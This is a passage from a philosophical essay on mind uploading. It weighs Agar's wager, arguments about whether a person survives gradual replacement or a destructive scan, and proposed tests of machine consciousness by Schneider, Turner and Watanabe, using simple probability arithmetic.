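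Epistemic modesty also has implications that Agar doesn't draw out. People who agree with Searle should take seriously the possibility that Kurzweil is right about computers. And if Agar should respect disagreement about consciousness, he should also respect disagreement about what life as an upload would be like. Kurzweil has thought about that question at length and expects enormous benefits. Much of his reputation rests on such predictions, so he has an interest in being right, but plenty of people with less at stake share his hopes.

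### Which comes first, and how far would an upload go?

Agar says repeatedly that his argument requires only that longevity escape velocity is likely to arrive before uploading. Danaher says on Philosophical Disquisitions that he can't follow this. If Agar is making a forecast, it doesn't help the future person who has to choose, because by then she either has the longevity treatments or she doesn't. If she doesn't, uploading may be her only way to survive. Agar could also mean that she should take whatever treatments exist and hope for better ones, but he doesn't say so, and a few extra months might not be worth more than a chance to upload.

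The first reading fits Agar's text, because he uses the forecast to predict what most candidates will be like and to advise on research today. But the forecast doesn't support that prediction, which requires that people who can upload will probably have longevity treatments already. Suppose, for illustration, that longevity escape velocity has a 10 percent chance of arriving this century and uploading a 5 percent chance, and that neither affects the other. Longevity treatment is twice as likely, yet in nine out of ten cases where people can upload, they don't have it. Agar's claim would follow if the work needed for uploading produced longevity treatments along the way, but learning to slice and scan brains contributes little to repairing arteries.

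In his 2012 reply, Agar explains further why success might be disappointing. Kurzweil imagines uploads converting ever more of the universe into thinking matter, until it is all "saturated with our intelligence". Agar suspects that such a mind would have little individuality left and values alien to ours. People who value being individuals have good reason not to risk their lives for that outcome.

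Danaher points out that an upload needn't expand in this way, but he asks how a more modest upload would differ from a person with an enhanced biological brain and an indefinitely long life. This is the best support for Agar's claim that the gain from uploading would be small, since the more an upload resembles us, the less it adds.

There are positions between these extremes, though. Longevity medicine wouldn't protect anyone from a plane crash, but an upload with a recent backup might survive the loss of its computer. Someone who thinks a restored backup would really be her could reasonably value this protection at more than a quarter of her life, even if she had no wish to become cleverer.

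### What is left of the wager

Agar was right that people can't ignore a view about consciousness just because they think it is probably false. The inequality also gives both sides a clearer question to argue about than whether uploading is rational in general. But he hasn't shown that the numbers make uploading a bad bet for every healthy person.

They may well do so for most. The 80 percent in his example covers only the chance that computers can think. Suppose someone is also 80 percent sure that a conscious upload would be her, and treats the two doubts as independent. Her chance of surviving falls to 64 percent, so success has to be worth more than 1.56 times as much as staying. The chance that the engineers make a mistake raises that threshold further.

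Success might also be worth less than it seems, because a conscious upload could have a terrible life. People in the forum discussion worry that a criminal might copy an upload and torture the copies for what feels like a very long time. One participant answers that criminals can already kidnap and torture people, yet nobody treats this as a reason to die. Others reply that a file is much easier to steal and hide than a person. Nobody knows how likely such futures are, but their value is below the 0 assigned to death, so they lower *U*.

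A healthy person who mostly wants a long life with her family therefore has a good reason to refuse, provided medicine can give her one. But suppose her sister most wants to see the planets of another star, a journey too long for any biological body, and values success five times as much as the life she would otherwise have. At 64 percent odds of success, uploading is worth 3.2 times as much to her as staying in her body. Agar could reply that most people don't share her ambition, or that she may have misjudged the odds, but Searle's Wager doesn't show that she would be irrational to upload.

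## Whether gradual replacement is safer than scanning and destroying the brain

The threshold in Agar's wager depends on the chance of surviving, which is the product of two other chances:

chance of surviving = (chance that the upload is conscious) × (chance that it is you, if it is conscious)

Multiplying the two factors doesn't require the two doubts to be independent, because the second factor is already conditional on the upload being conscious. Suppose a woman gives any upload an 80 percent chance of being conscious. She thinks a conscious upload has a 50 percent chance of being her if technicians scan and destroy her brain, and a 90 percent chance if they replace it piece by piece.

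| Route | Conscious | You, if conscious | You survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Gradual | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

With these numbers, a successful upload has to be worth more than 2.5 times her biological life to justify the scan, but only about 1.4 times to justify gradual replacement. Neither route can raise her chance of success above 0.8, because both end with the same hardware doing the brain's work, and installing it gradually doesn't help if it can't support experience.

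If the two routes used different hardware, integrated information theory might favour one of them, but because of the hardware, not the speed.

The choice between gradual replacement and scanning matters less to people who doubt that uploads are conscious. Gradual replacement is worth 32 percentage points to this woman, but it would be worth only 8 if she gave uploads a 20 percent chance of being conscious.

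It is hard to see why someone would survive the scan but not gradual replacement. So the 40-point gap between the woman's two identity estimates is her confidence that replacement would preserve her and scanning would kill her. If that combination makes no sense, gradual replacement does not reduce the identity risk.

### Two arguments about Dave

Chalmers offers one argument that destructive uploading would kill a person and another that a person would survive gradual uploading. In both, he assumes that the upload is conscious.

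For the pessimistic argument, suppose that technicians upload Dave without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's house and Dave's friends, because BioDave is Dave. The argument then runs:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
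3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Schneider and Mandik discuss a similar case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan uploads to escape a brain tumour but wakes up on the operating table, still in his original body. It is hard to see how killing Jake just before he woke could have moved him into the machine, and the second premise rests on this intuition.

Someone can reject that premise by holding that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely connected to him. On this view, BioDave is Dave as long as BioDave exists, and otherwise DigiDave is. The drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happens to a different body, perhaps in another building.

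Rejecting the first premise means saying that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave lives. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, they seem to be the same person, although one might have a headache that the other doesn't feel. Mandik has suggested that a mind might be abstract, like a novel, which remains one story no matter how many copies exist. However, printed copies of a novel still contain the same story over time, whereas the two Daves would start to have different thoughts within moments.

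Chalmers thinks optimists should instead treat the case as fission. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a person whose two brain hemispheres go on living in separate bodies. He argued that neither resulting person is identical to the original, but that the original's relation to each matters as much as identity does. Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave in this sense. This is a reasonable way to describe the case, though it doesn't settle which of them would own Dave's property.

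Carboncopies, Koene's foundation, questions why BioDave's opinion should count for more than DigiDave's. DigiDave would feel that the procedure had worked, and BioDave would be just as convinced that it had failed. That is a fair objection to taking BioDave's disappointment as evidence of failure. But DigiDave would feel the same if he were a new person with Dave's memories, so his satisfaction isn't evidence of success either.

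People's judgments of such cases depend heavily on their theory of identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that included a question about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Overall, 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death. Among those who thought a person continues through memories and other psychological links, 67 percent leaned towards survival and 22 percent towards death. Among those who thought a person continues as a brain or a living organism, 12 percent leaned towards survival and 70 percent towards death. The survey had no question about uploading.

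For the optimistic argument, suppose that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job.

1. Each month, the person after the replacement is the same person as the one before it.
2. If that is true of all 100 months, the person at the end is Dave.
3. So the person at the end is Dave.

The second premise only applies the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing 1 percent of a brain can end a person's existence. Surgeons could also replace less at each step, down to a single neuron. If losing one neuron could kill Dave, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing all of us without our knowledge.

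A critic can answer that survival comes in degrees, and that each replacement takes away a little of Dave until nothing is left. Chalmers objects that the normal turnover of matter in a brain would then kill people too. This objection is weaker than it looks, because normal turnover leaves a living brain at the end. Someone who thinks a person is a living organ or organism can say that normal turnover preserves that organ or organism, while the surgery gradually removes it.

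Chalmers strengthens his argument by supposing that Dave is awake throughout. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt his stream of consciousness, so a single stream runs from start to finish, which Chalmers thinks is extremely strong evidence of a single person. But an unbroken stream can't be necessary for survival, since people survive dreamless sleep. The philosopher Barry Dainton accounts for sleep by requiring only that the capacity for a single stream persists. On his view, Dave survives gradual replacement but not the scan. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, disputes the claim that scanning destroys a person by breaking the stream.

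### Doubts about both routes

Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi don't expect anyone to survive by either route. They argue that in destructive uploading, the person would have to move from her brain to a computer without passing through the space between, which the objects around us don't do. In *Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012), they call such a movement "oddly discontinuous".

Chalmers answers with the example of Yale University, which he says moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713. If its governors moved it by decree, it changed places without travelling through the towns in between. Databases can move this way too. These examples refute a general rule that no object can move discontinuously, but they may not tell us much about people, because a university's location depends largely on what its members agree to say. Chalmers himself warns against drawing conclusions about people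 from the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank over the years, because whether it is still the same ship may be partly a matter of words, while survival seems to be more than that.

Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading has the same defect as scanning and destroying the brain, because there must be a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes to life. Chalmers replies that no such moment occurs, because the system goes from all biological to 99 percent biological and 1 percent silicon, then to 98 and 2, and so on, working as one brain throughout.

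Chalmers is right about the procedure he describes, but a company could sell a different one that sounds similar. If tiny devices recorded a customer's neurons over a year and a computer then started up with the results, that would be a slow scan, and Corabi and Schneider's description would fit it. Uploading is gradual only if each replacement joins the working brain before the next neuron is removed.

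They also imagine gradually uploading one person to two places. If the process preserves continuity of consciousness, both uploads seem to be continuous with the original person, yet one person can't be two. Chalmers replies that both replacements would have to work with the same remaining neurons, so for most of the process they would form one system. If they separated later, that would be fission, a puzzle that also arises without uploading, since surgeons could in principle slowly split a living brain.

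Corabi and Schneider restated their pessimism about both routes in 2014. Someone who shares it should put the second factor near zero for both routes, which makes her chance of surviving close to zero even if she is certain that uploads are conscious.

### Speeding up the replacement

So far, it is consistent to hold that Dave would survive gradual replacement but die in the scan. Chalmers challenges this view by speeding the replacement up. If Dave can survive a process that takes 100 months, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which looks very much like destructive uploading.

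In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) take this reasoning further and conclude that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must have the same result. They assume that every procedure works perfectly and ends with the same physical object, an artificial brain made of tiny artificial neurons. They then connect the two procedures through instantaneous replacement, in which devices inside the skull study every neuron and all take over at once when a switch is flipped.

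An artificial brain built from a scan differs mainly in location from one that takes over instantly inside the skull. Wiley and Koene argue that location can't matter. Even inside the skull, each neuron's job passes to a device roughly 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres away. Across a whole brain, these distances add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres, so a few more metres across an operating theatre should make no difference. If distance did matter, there would have to be either an exact distance at which the patient dies or a range over which she becomes partly someone else, and they find both absurd.

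Wiley and Koene then apply the same argument to speed. Replacing a brain in 100 days means replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day means replacing a million a second. If speed mattered, survival would have to stop suddenly or fade away somewhere between these rates and an instant switch, although the finished brain would be the same in every case. They prefer the simpler theory that speed is irrelevant.

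This looks like the mistake in the heap-of-sand paradox. Wiley and Koene reply that everybody agrees a heap differs from a grain, whereas the dispute here is about whether the two ends differ. But the argument about BioDave and DigiDave gives people who fear the scan a reason to think they do. Wiley and Koene set aside cases where the original survives, noting that engineers could also do in-place replacement without harming the original brain. That is true, but it would be a different procedure from the one Dave goes through, in which there is only ever one working brain.

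The argument about distance is fairly convincing, but the argument about speed relies too heavily on the finished brains being identical. Suppose an artificial brain exactly like Dave's formed by chance in another galaxy. It would not be Dave, because nothing about Dave caused it to exist. So whether a brain is a particular person can depend on how it came about, even if examining the brain would not reveal the difference. The question is whether the speed of replacement is one of the facts about a brain's history that matter.

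Wiley and Koene also don't show that anyone would survive either procedure. By their argument, the woman in the example has to bring her estimates of 50 and 90 percent together, but she could become more hopeful about the scan or more worried about replacement. They recommend hope for both, because books and songs survive copying and bodies survive the replacement of their matter. Those comparisons won't convince someone who thinks a person is more like one particular copy of a book than like its text.

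### Old parts and new parts

Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends the combination that Wiley and Koene reject. A car remains the same car if it gets a new part at each service, but not if the mechanics throw away every part overnight and assemble the same model from new ones. So most people already think the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects.

Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. A statue is round today largely because it was round yesterday. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and someone built an exact match, even from the same matter, it would be a replica, because the old statue's states wouldn't have caused the new one's in this way.

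New parts can become old parts. Once a replacement has worked alongside the rest for long enough, the object has absorbed it, and it helps to carry the object forward. Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 equal parts in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. He measures the strength of the causal link by the share of old parts at work. After ten units, the link is:

- 97 percent if one part changes per unit of time
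- 85 percent if five parts change per unit
- 70 percent if ten parts change per unit

If all 100 parts change at once, the link is zero. Weber concludes that gradual uploading slowly turns a single brain from tissue into silicon, while instant replacement and scanning destroy one brain and supply another. If a person survives only as long as her mind's hardware does, she survives gradual uploading but not scanning.

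The model provides an answer to Wiley and Koene's objection that speed can't matter in itself, but the result depends heavily on how long a new part takes to become an old one, which nobody knows. Suppose surgeons replace a brain in a day, at a million neurons per second. If a chip becomes an old part after one second's work, only about a million of the brain's 86 billion parts are new at any moment, and the causal link stays above 99.99 percent. If a chip takes a week to become old, every chip is still new when the day ends, and the link has fallen to zero. It isn't obvious that any experiment could show which time is right, since the patient would behave the same either way.

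Weber's account also suggests that the person's survival depends on how long the chips have been working, not how slowly the neurons die. Engineers could let each chip share its neuron's work for a year and then shut down all the neurons at once. The person should survive, because by then the chips would be old parts.

A scan also provides a causal link, since DigiDave remembers Dave's childhood because Dave's brain stored those memories and the scanner read them. Weber therefore needs the further claim that the link must run through a continuing piece of hardware. He says this is arguably the standard view, but admits that philosophers still dispute it. On the wider view, any causal connection is enough, so scanning is no worse than gradual replacement.

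Weber adds that people who identify themselves with a living organism can also prefer the gradual route. It replaces only the brain and leaves the rest of the body alive, whereas he assumes that scanning destroys the whole body. But such a person would still have an ageing body, and by her own theory she would die when she left it.

His argument shows that it is reasonable to prefer gradual replacement, which is all he claims, though it does not prove that scanning kills. A small doubt about scanning is enough to justify the preference, because gradual replacement has no disadvantage as far as identity is concerned. Someone who is 90 percent sure that Wiley and Koene are right still has a 10 percent doubt. If all of that doubt favours Weber, and uploads have an 80 percent chance of being conscious, gradual replacement raises her chance of surviving by 8 percentage points.

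Engineering problems could make gradual replacement riskier than scanning. Wiley, Koene and Weber all assume flawless technology, but gradual replacement requires chips that exchange chemicals with living neurons throughout the process, while an emulation built from a scan doesn't have to interact with living cells. With the example's estimates of 50 percent for scanning and 90 percent for gradual replacement, and if every failure were fatal, scanning would be the better choice if gradual replacement were less than five-ninths as likely as scanning to work as planned.

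Accepting Weber's view also makes successful gradual replacement less valuable. Much of uploading's appeal is that people could make backups and move to better computers, and both involve copying. If someone prefers gradual replacement because she thinks a copy would not be her, she can't count on a backup to save her after an accident, even though her new brain would be more durable.

### What going slowly can do about consciousness

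None of this affects the first factor. Chalmers and Weber both assume that replacement preserves experience. If chips can't support experience, gradual replacement would still end it, only more slowly. Weber notes that if a biological theory of consciousness is correct, there would probably be a break in mental life partway through.

Gradual replacement does have the practical advantage of guarding well against faulty engineering, because surgeons can stop partway. A scan destroys the brain before anyone can judge the result, but a patient whose brain is 5 percent silicon still has most of her neurons. If a chip garbles her speech or blurs her sight, the surgeons can take it out and try again.

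Gradual replacement is a much poorer safeguard against chips that work perfectly but are unconscious. Somebody has to notice the loss of consciousness to stop the process in time, and in the fading qualia argument nobody notices Joe's experience fading.

The option to stop is still worth something to anyone who thinks, like Schneider and Mandik, that somebody might notice the loss of experience. The woman in the example has a 20 percent chance of ending up with hardware that can't support experience. If there is a one in four chance that somebody would notice in time for the surgeons to save her, the risk that gradual uploading ends her life falls from 28 percent to 23 percent. Her chance of surviving as an upload is still 72 percent, and the 5-point reduction in risk comes from cases in which she stays at least partly biological. The option adds nothing if she thinks nobody could notice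 the loss.

She could also decide in advance to stop at a certain point, however well she felt. Whether this would help depends on how experience disappears. If it fades in proportion to the neurons replaced, stopping at 30 percent would save most of it. If Mogensen is right that it need not fade in step with the replacements, stopping early enough could save all of it. If experience depended on a few crucial circuits, the order of replacement would matter more than the total, and surgeons could leave the regions that seem most involved in experience until last.

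Stopping at a planned point protects her because she gives up on completing the upload. With 30 percent of her brain replaced, she would still have about 60 billion neurons that could age and die. To stop depending on them, she would have to replace the regions most likely to matter for consciousness, without knowing whether the earlier replacements had already diminished hers.

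## Whether a test could settle the matter before anyone uploads

A woman who had 30 percent of her brain replaced with chips would badly want to know whether the chips support experience. We usually learn what people are experiencing by asking them, but we would learn very little from asking a finished upload, and we might not learn much more from asking her.

### What "I am conscious" is worth as evidence

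Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely to turn up when the first is true. The likelihood ratio measures this. For an upload, it is the probability that the upload would say "I am conscious" if it has experiences, divided by the probability that it would say so if it has none. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A functional isomorph says whatever the original person would have said, so it says "I am conscious" whether or not it is conscious. The probability of that answer is 1 in both cases, which makes the likelihood ratio 1, so hearing the answer shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Someone who gives an upload an 80 percent chance of being conscious should still give it 80 percent after a long and moving conversation with it. Asking a thousand uploads wouldn't help, because the combined ratio would still be 1.

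The conversation could still provide evidence about the engineering, though. Someone who is 90 percent sure of Chalmers's principle and 90 percent sure that the upload has the original's organisation is 81 percent sure that it is conscious. If the upload passes for the original in every way, she can become more confident about its organisation, and her 81 percent can rise towards 90. It can't rise further, because nothing the upload says bears on whether organisation is enough for consciousness.

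Kurzweil expects uploads to convince people anyway. In a passage quoted by Agar, he predicts that they will have all the emotional cues that persuade us today that humans are conscious, make people laugh and cry, and get mad at anyone who doubts them. Agar replies that Searle would expect the same, and compares the uploads' persuasiveness to that of a subprime lender who assures home buyers that they will manage the repayments. Greater intelligence doesn't help settle the matter, since a brilliant upload would be more convincing whether or not it felt anything.

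Agar describes Kurzweil's argument as pragmatic. It may be a good reason to treat existing uploads well, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to become one.

### The chip test

Schneider wants people to check for themselves while most of the brain is still alive. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe her chip test, which would go roughly as follows:

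1. Surgeons choose a small region that contributes to experience, temporarily suppress its activity, and let a chip do its work.
2. The person examines her own experience and says whether anything has changed. Part of her visual field might have gone, for example.
3. If she notices a loss, she reports it and the surgeons stop.
4. If she notices none, they go on to the next region. The test succeeds completely if they replace the whole brain and she never detects a loss.

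Each chip has to replace less tissue than would be crucial for consciousness under any theory being considered. Otherwise a single chip might end the patient's experience, leaving nobody to notice. Schneider trusts what a person says about their own experience just after one small part of their brain is replaced, but she doesn't trust such reports from a fully silicon brain.

The person's report depends on the signals the chip sends. If the chip sends exactly the signals the neurons would have sent, she reports no change. If she does report a change, the chip must have sent different signals, which may only mean that it is faulty. Engineers would presumably adjust the chip until she stopped reporting a change, but they couldn't tell whether they had restored her experience or only changed what she reported.

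Schneider thinks real chips will always differ from neurons at a fine enough scale, so a loss of experience might show up in the subject's report. How much evidence a successful test provides then depends on how likely the loss is to show up. The table assumes the chips have no ordinary faults, so a chip that supports experience never changes the report.

| Chance that a loss of experience would show in the report | Likelihood ratio of "nothing has changed" | Someone who was 80% sure becomes | Someone who was 20% sure becomes |
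|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 84% | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | 89% | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 98% | 71% |

So the test could be very informative, but only for someone who already believes that an unconscious chip would probably give itself away.

Udell and Schwitzgebel make a similar point without numbers. They call it the audience problem. People who are confident that chips can support consciousness don't need the test. People who want the test worry that a silicon brain could sincerely report experiences it doesn't have, and they should have the same worry about a brain that is half or even a tenth silicon.

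Udell and Schwitzgebel use a deliberately crude model of introspection to illustrate how someone with a chip in her brain could be wrong about what she feels. Suppose the brain has an introspection module that detects what a person is feeling by sending queries to other regions. One of them, region B, normally produces the experience of thirst. Surgeons replace it with a chip that does the same information processing. When the module queries the chip, it gets back much the same signal as before, and the person concludes, after careful reflection, that she still feels thirsty. Even if nobody designed the chip to deceive her, she could be wrong simply because it replicates region B's function so well. Real introspection is surely messier, but they think a similar problem would arise in any realistic model.

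Some philosophers hold that genuine introspection can't be wrong, because a judgement about an experience contains the experience itself. This doesn't make the test reliable, because on their view a silicon brain without experience isn't introspecting when it says it feels thirsty. We would still need to know whether the half-silicon person is introspecting or only behaving as if they were.

After one small replacement, nearly all of the brain is still living tissue, which gives a much better reason for trust than a finished upload does. But the remaining neurons can't respond to a missing experience unless the signals reaching them change. The test also has to continue well beyond the first chip, and Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that an error can be easier to fall into gradually.

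They do see a use for the test. Someone who accepts integrated information theory, for instance, might worry that an upload made in one go would behave like the person but have a quite different internal structure. Installing the chips one by one among living neurons might expose the difference. This would test whether the upload preserves the brain's organisation, but not whether that organisation is enough for consciousness.

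Agar describes a smaller experiment of the same kind. Neuroscientists remove the parts of your brain that do calculations, preserve them so that they can put them back, and install an implant that calculates in much the way people do. Then they ask you to multiply 5 by 5 and say whether it feels any different. Agar doubts that you would notice anything even if Searle is right, because it isn't clear that multiplying has an experience of its own. You would be aware of arriving at 25 whether your brain or the implant did the calculation.

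You could try doing it the long way, starting with 5 and adding 5 four times. You would be conscious of reaching 10, then 15, then 20. But Agar says it would be hard to tell whether the implant was thinking or was calculating unconsciously and sending the results to the conscious part of your mind. He compares this to having Alzheimer's disease and an electronic assistant that supplies forgotten names. A patient probably knows that she has the assistant, but you might not know that your implant was making up for a loss.

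Arithmetic favours Agar's argument because so much of it may already be unconscious. A chip that replaced part of the visual system would be a fairer test of Schneider's idea. But information about colour could reach the regions that control speech, just as information about sums could, and the person would then say "I see red" even if they had no experience of red.

A chip would also have to run at the same speed as the neurons around it, so the test couldn't show that consciousness survives at the speeds Kurzweil looks forward to. Agar points out that the brain's unconscious processing, such as working out where to put a hand to catch a ball, is much faster than conscious thought, and he wonders whether there is a speed above which experience is impossible. That is speculation, but someone who took it seriously would need to run her upload slowly.

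### A machine that has never heard of consciousness

Schneider devised her other test, the AI Consciousness Test, with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, and they describe it in *Is Anyone Home?* in Scientific American. The test involves questioning a machine about ideas such as two people swapping bodies, as in the film *Freaky Friday*, or a mind surviving death. Most adults easily understand stories about these ideas. Schneider and Turner think this is because people know from the inside what it is like to be conscious, and that a being with no experience would find such ideas extremely hard to grasp.

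The easiest questions ask whether the machine thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self. Harder ones cover body swaps, reincarnation and the philosophical problem of why there is any experience at all. In the most demanding version, testers wait to see whether the machine invents such an idea without human help. Schneider and Turner consider passing sufficient evidence of consciousness but not necessary, since a baby or a dog would fail.

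A machine that had read human writing about the soul could pass the test by imitation. So Schneider and Turner would keep it in a "box" until the test was over, without internet access or any information about experience or neuroscience.

An upload of an adult can't meet this condition because its memories include what the person heard, read and thought about minds. Engineers could try deleting those memories, but that would remove so much of the person's life that the result would hardly be the person who wanted to know whether to upload. Even emulating a newborn's brain and raising it in isolation from all talk of consciousness wouldn't solve the problem. Isolation would keep the emulation from repeating what people say, but it would still have a copy of the brain functions that lead people to say it. If the biological child would have grown up to wonder about an afterlife, a functional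 isomorph of the child would too, whether or not it was conscious.

The test might still help indirectly. If a machine built from scratch on ordinary chips asked, unprompted, whether it was more than its hardware, that would be some evidence that chips can support experience. It would be better evidence than an upload's testimony, because an unconscious machine that wasn't copied from a human brain would be less likely to talk that way than an unconscious upload. We still wouldn't know whether a particular upload had the right organisation.

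Udell and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a test would provide strong evidence. The machine must know enough to understand the questions without knowing enough to fake the answers. It should be able to discuss a film about two people swapping jobs but, if it is unconscious, struggle to discuss one about two people swapping bodies. One sample question is whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. It needs some concept of survival to answer at all, and words such as "sad" to answer as a conscious being might. A machine that linked deletion with death and death with sadness could then say it would be sad to be deleted, and those links might fully explain its answer without any reference to experience.

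The human case differs because a neuroscientist's account of why a person talks about her experience presumably describes the processes that make her conscious. The test was meant to find out whether the same is true of the machine, so the audience problem returns. Bishop (2018), in *Is Anyone Home?*, a commentary that borrows Schneider and Turner's title, calls the test "purely behavioral". He generally doubts that computation could produce consciousness, and new behaviour from a computer gives someone with that view little reason to change it.

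The philosopher Barbara Montero suggested that the test sets the bar too high. Schneider replies in *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* that a machine could fail it and still be conscious. She says she has always wanted a toolkit of tests, including measures based on integrated information theory and a test she developed with Bailey. Her reply answers Montero, but not Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection that a machine could pass and still be unconscious. A toolkit would help only if at least one of its tests had a likelihood ratio well above 1 for the people who doubt.

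### Joining half a brain to a machine

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, thinks no outside observation can settle whether a machine is conscious. He proposes that people connect the machine to their own brains and find out through their own experience.

Watanabe's idea comes from an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry's studies of patients who had this operation suggested that each hemisphere then has its own stream of consciousness. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, and an intact brain combines the two halves into one scene. Watanabe proposes replacing one hemisphere with an artificial one and asking whether the person still sees a single scene. If they do, he writes on his laboratory's University of Tokyo page, "we must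 conclude" that visual consciousness has emerged in the machine.

The connection would be a chip with electrodes on both sides. Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* explains that surgeons would cut the corpus callosum and two smaller fibre bundles, then insert the chip, coated with biological tissue, so the cut fibres could grow back onto it.

Ordinary implants can't provide this kind of evidence. A cochlear implant lets a deaf person hear, but her living brain does the hearing. Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, argues that linking a living hemisphere to a machine one is different because the fibres between hemispheres don't carry everything a person sees. If the living hemisphere receives too little to construct a detailed picture of the machine's side, but the person still sees one, the machine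 must be contributing experience of its own. The argument assumes that each hemisphere produces its own half of the scene. The abstract of a lecture he gave, OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), calls this a "master-master" system and describes the assumption as widely believed.

If the person reported a unified scene, it would show that the connection worked and that the artificial hemisphere processed vision well enough to cooperate with a living one. That would be a much richer result than an implant that can multiply. A sceptic could still say that the living hemisphere was producing the whole scene, using the signals it received and filling in the rest. This objection is compatible with Seth's account of experience as prediction.

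The research on split brains is also less settled than the proposal requires. *Split brain* (2017) reports extensive tests on two patients. As earlier research would predict, they couldn't compare objects across the two halves of the visual field. But their responses in other tasks suggested that their consciousness stayed unified even though their perception was divided. Two patients are too few to overturn the older view, but if one consciousness can span two disconnected hemispheres, a unified scene is a less reliable sign of where experience arises.

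Watanabe himself comes close to stating a more basic difficulty. He says that if the machine is conscious, two objects on its side could look different to the person even though the signals crossing the connection don't distinguish them. He describes this as "clearly violating the law of physics", but thinks something like it probably happens in every intact brain. Unless physics is wrong about this, the living hemisphere can't react to a difference that no signal carries to it. So if the living hemisphere controls the person's speech, she can't report the difference. If the artificial hemisphere controls it, her report is no better evidence of consciousness than an upload's.

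The same goes for the report of a unified scene. An unconscious machine hemisphere that sent the same signals as a conscious one would leave the living hemisphere in the same state. The person would say, and believe, that she saw everything. After the surgeons disconnected the machine, she would remember a complete scene, because her living hemisphere would have stored that memory in either case. Her report would be strong evidence only for someone who accepts Watanabe's claim that such a report requires experience in both hemispheres.

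Watanabe also suggests a more modest experiment, in which researchers would cut the link between an animal's two brain hemispheres and replace it with an artificial one. The new link could filter out the irregular fluctuations in neural activity, which he thinks are consciousness itself. If the animal could match objects across its visual field with the full link but not with the filtered one, he would count this as strong support for his theory. The result would suggest that the fluctuations help the hemispheres work together. But matching objects is a behaviour, and a sceptic could accept that it requires the fluctuations without accepting that they are experience.

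Watanabe has since turned his test into a way of uploading. Each living hemisphere would be paired with an artificial one, and memories would pass across. When the living hemispheres died, the artificial ones would carry on and then join up. This would let someone try the hardware before depending on it, but it leaves the identity risk unresolved. According to Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, there could be up to three conscious beings at the end, with no clear answer to which of them is the patient. All of this is still theoretical. In 2022 Watanabe thought the hardware might be ready in about a decade if everything went well, and that getting the artificial network to behave like a living brain would be harder.

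### What a tested theory could add

Udell and Schwitzgebel distinguish a neutral test, which people with conflicting theories could all accept, from a correct theory of consciousness, which engineers could apply to the machine. They think a neutral test would be second best to a theory, and a theory would certainly be useful. If human experience turned out to depend on a particular kind of feedback between brain regions, for example, nobody would need to risk an upload without it.

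Finding such a theory is hard even in humans. According to Neuroscience News, Hakwan Lau's team studied the visual tricks researchers use to make people aware or unaware of an image. These tricks change more than awareness, so present methods can't separate having an experience from merely processing information.

Better methods would reduce that problem, but theories of consciousness also rely on what people report, and reports depend on the signals in the brain. Experiments can therefore show which signals matter, but not whether anything besides signals does. Suppose Seth is right that experience requires metabolism, and researchers altered the metabolism of some neurons. If the neurons' signals changed, the person might report that her experience had changed too, but a functionalist would say that the signals made the difference. If the signals stayed the same, her report would too, even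 if her experience had changed.

In *Creating Conscious Machines*, Watanabe (2024) hopes to solve this problem by discovering natural laws that connect brain activity with experience and testing them on artificial brains. He has compared this with Arthur Eddington's confirmation of Einstein's theory of relativity. But Eddington could test Einstein's theory against Newton's because they predicted different amounts by which the sun would bend starlight. Functionalists and biological naturalists make the same prediction about what a perfect artificial brain would say, so its reports couldn't show which view is right.

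Evidence could count against some versions of the biological view. Jaeger doubts that any program could keep up with what living cells do, so an emulation that behaved like its original for decades would be strong evidence against his view. Seth might change his mind if a theory that mentioned only organisation explained in detail why pain feels bad and why seeing differs from hearing. Requiring metabolism as well would then seem to explain nothing more. That would be a good reason to drop the requirement, but it would rest on a preference for simpler theories, not on a test of any machine.

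Someone more firmly committed to the view that only living things feel could accept all of this and still hold that view. Suppose she gives chips a 5 percent chance of supporting experience and is sure that an unconscious chip would pass any test a conscious one would. Every successful chip test then leaves her at 5 percent. She isn't irrational, since the likelihood ratio is 1, but she can't claim that she is only waiting for the results.

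## How the odds and the alternatives change the decision

If no test is likely to settle whether an upload would be conscious, anyone deciding whether to upload has to rely on an estimate. A natural starting point is the opinions of other people, especially those who have studied the question. Researchers have surveyed several such groups, but most of the survey questions don't separate whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person.

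### What philosophers and other experts think

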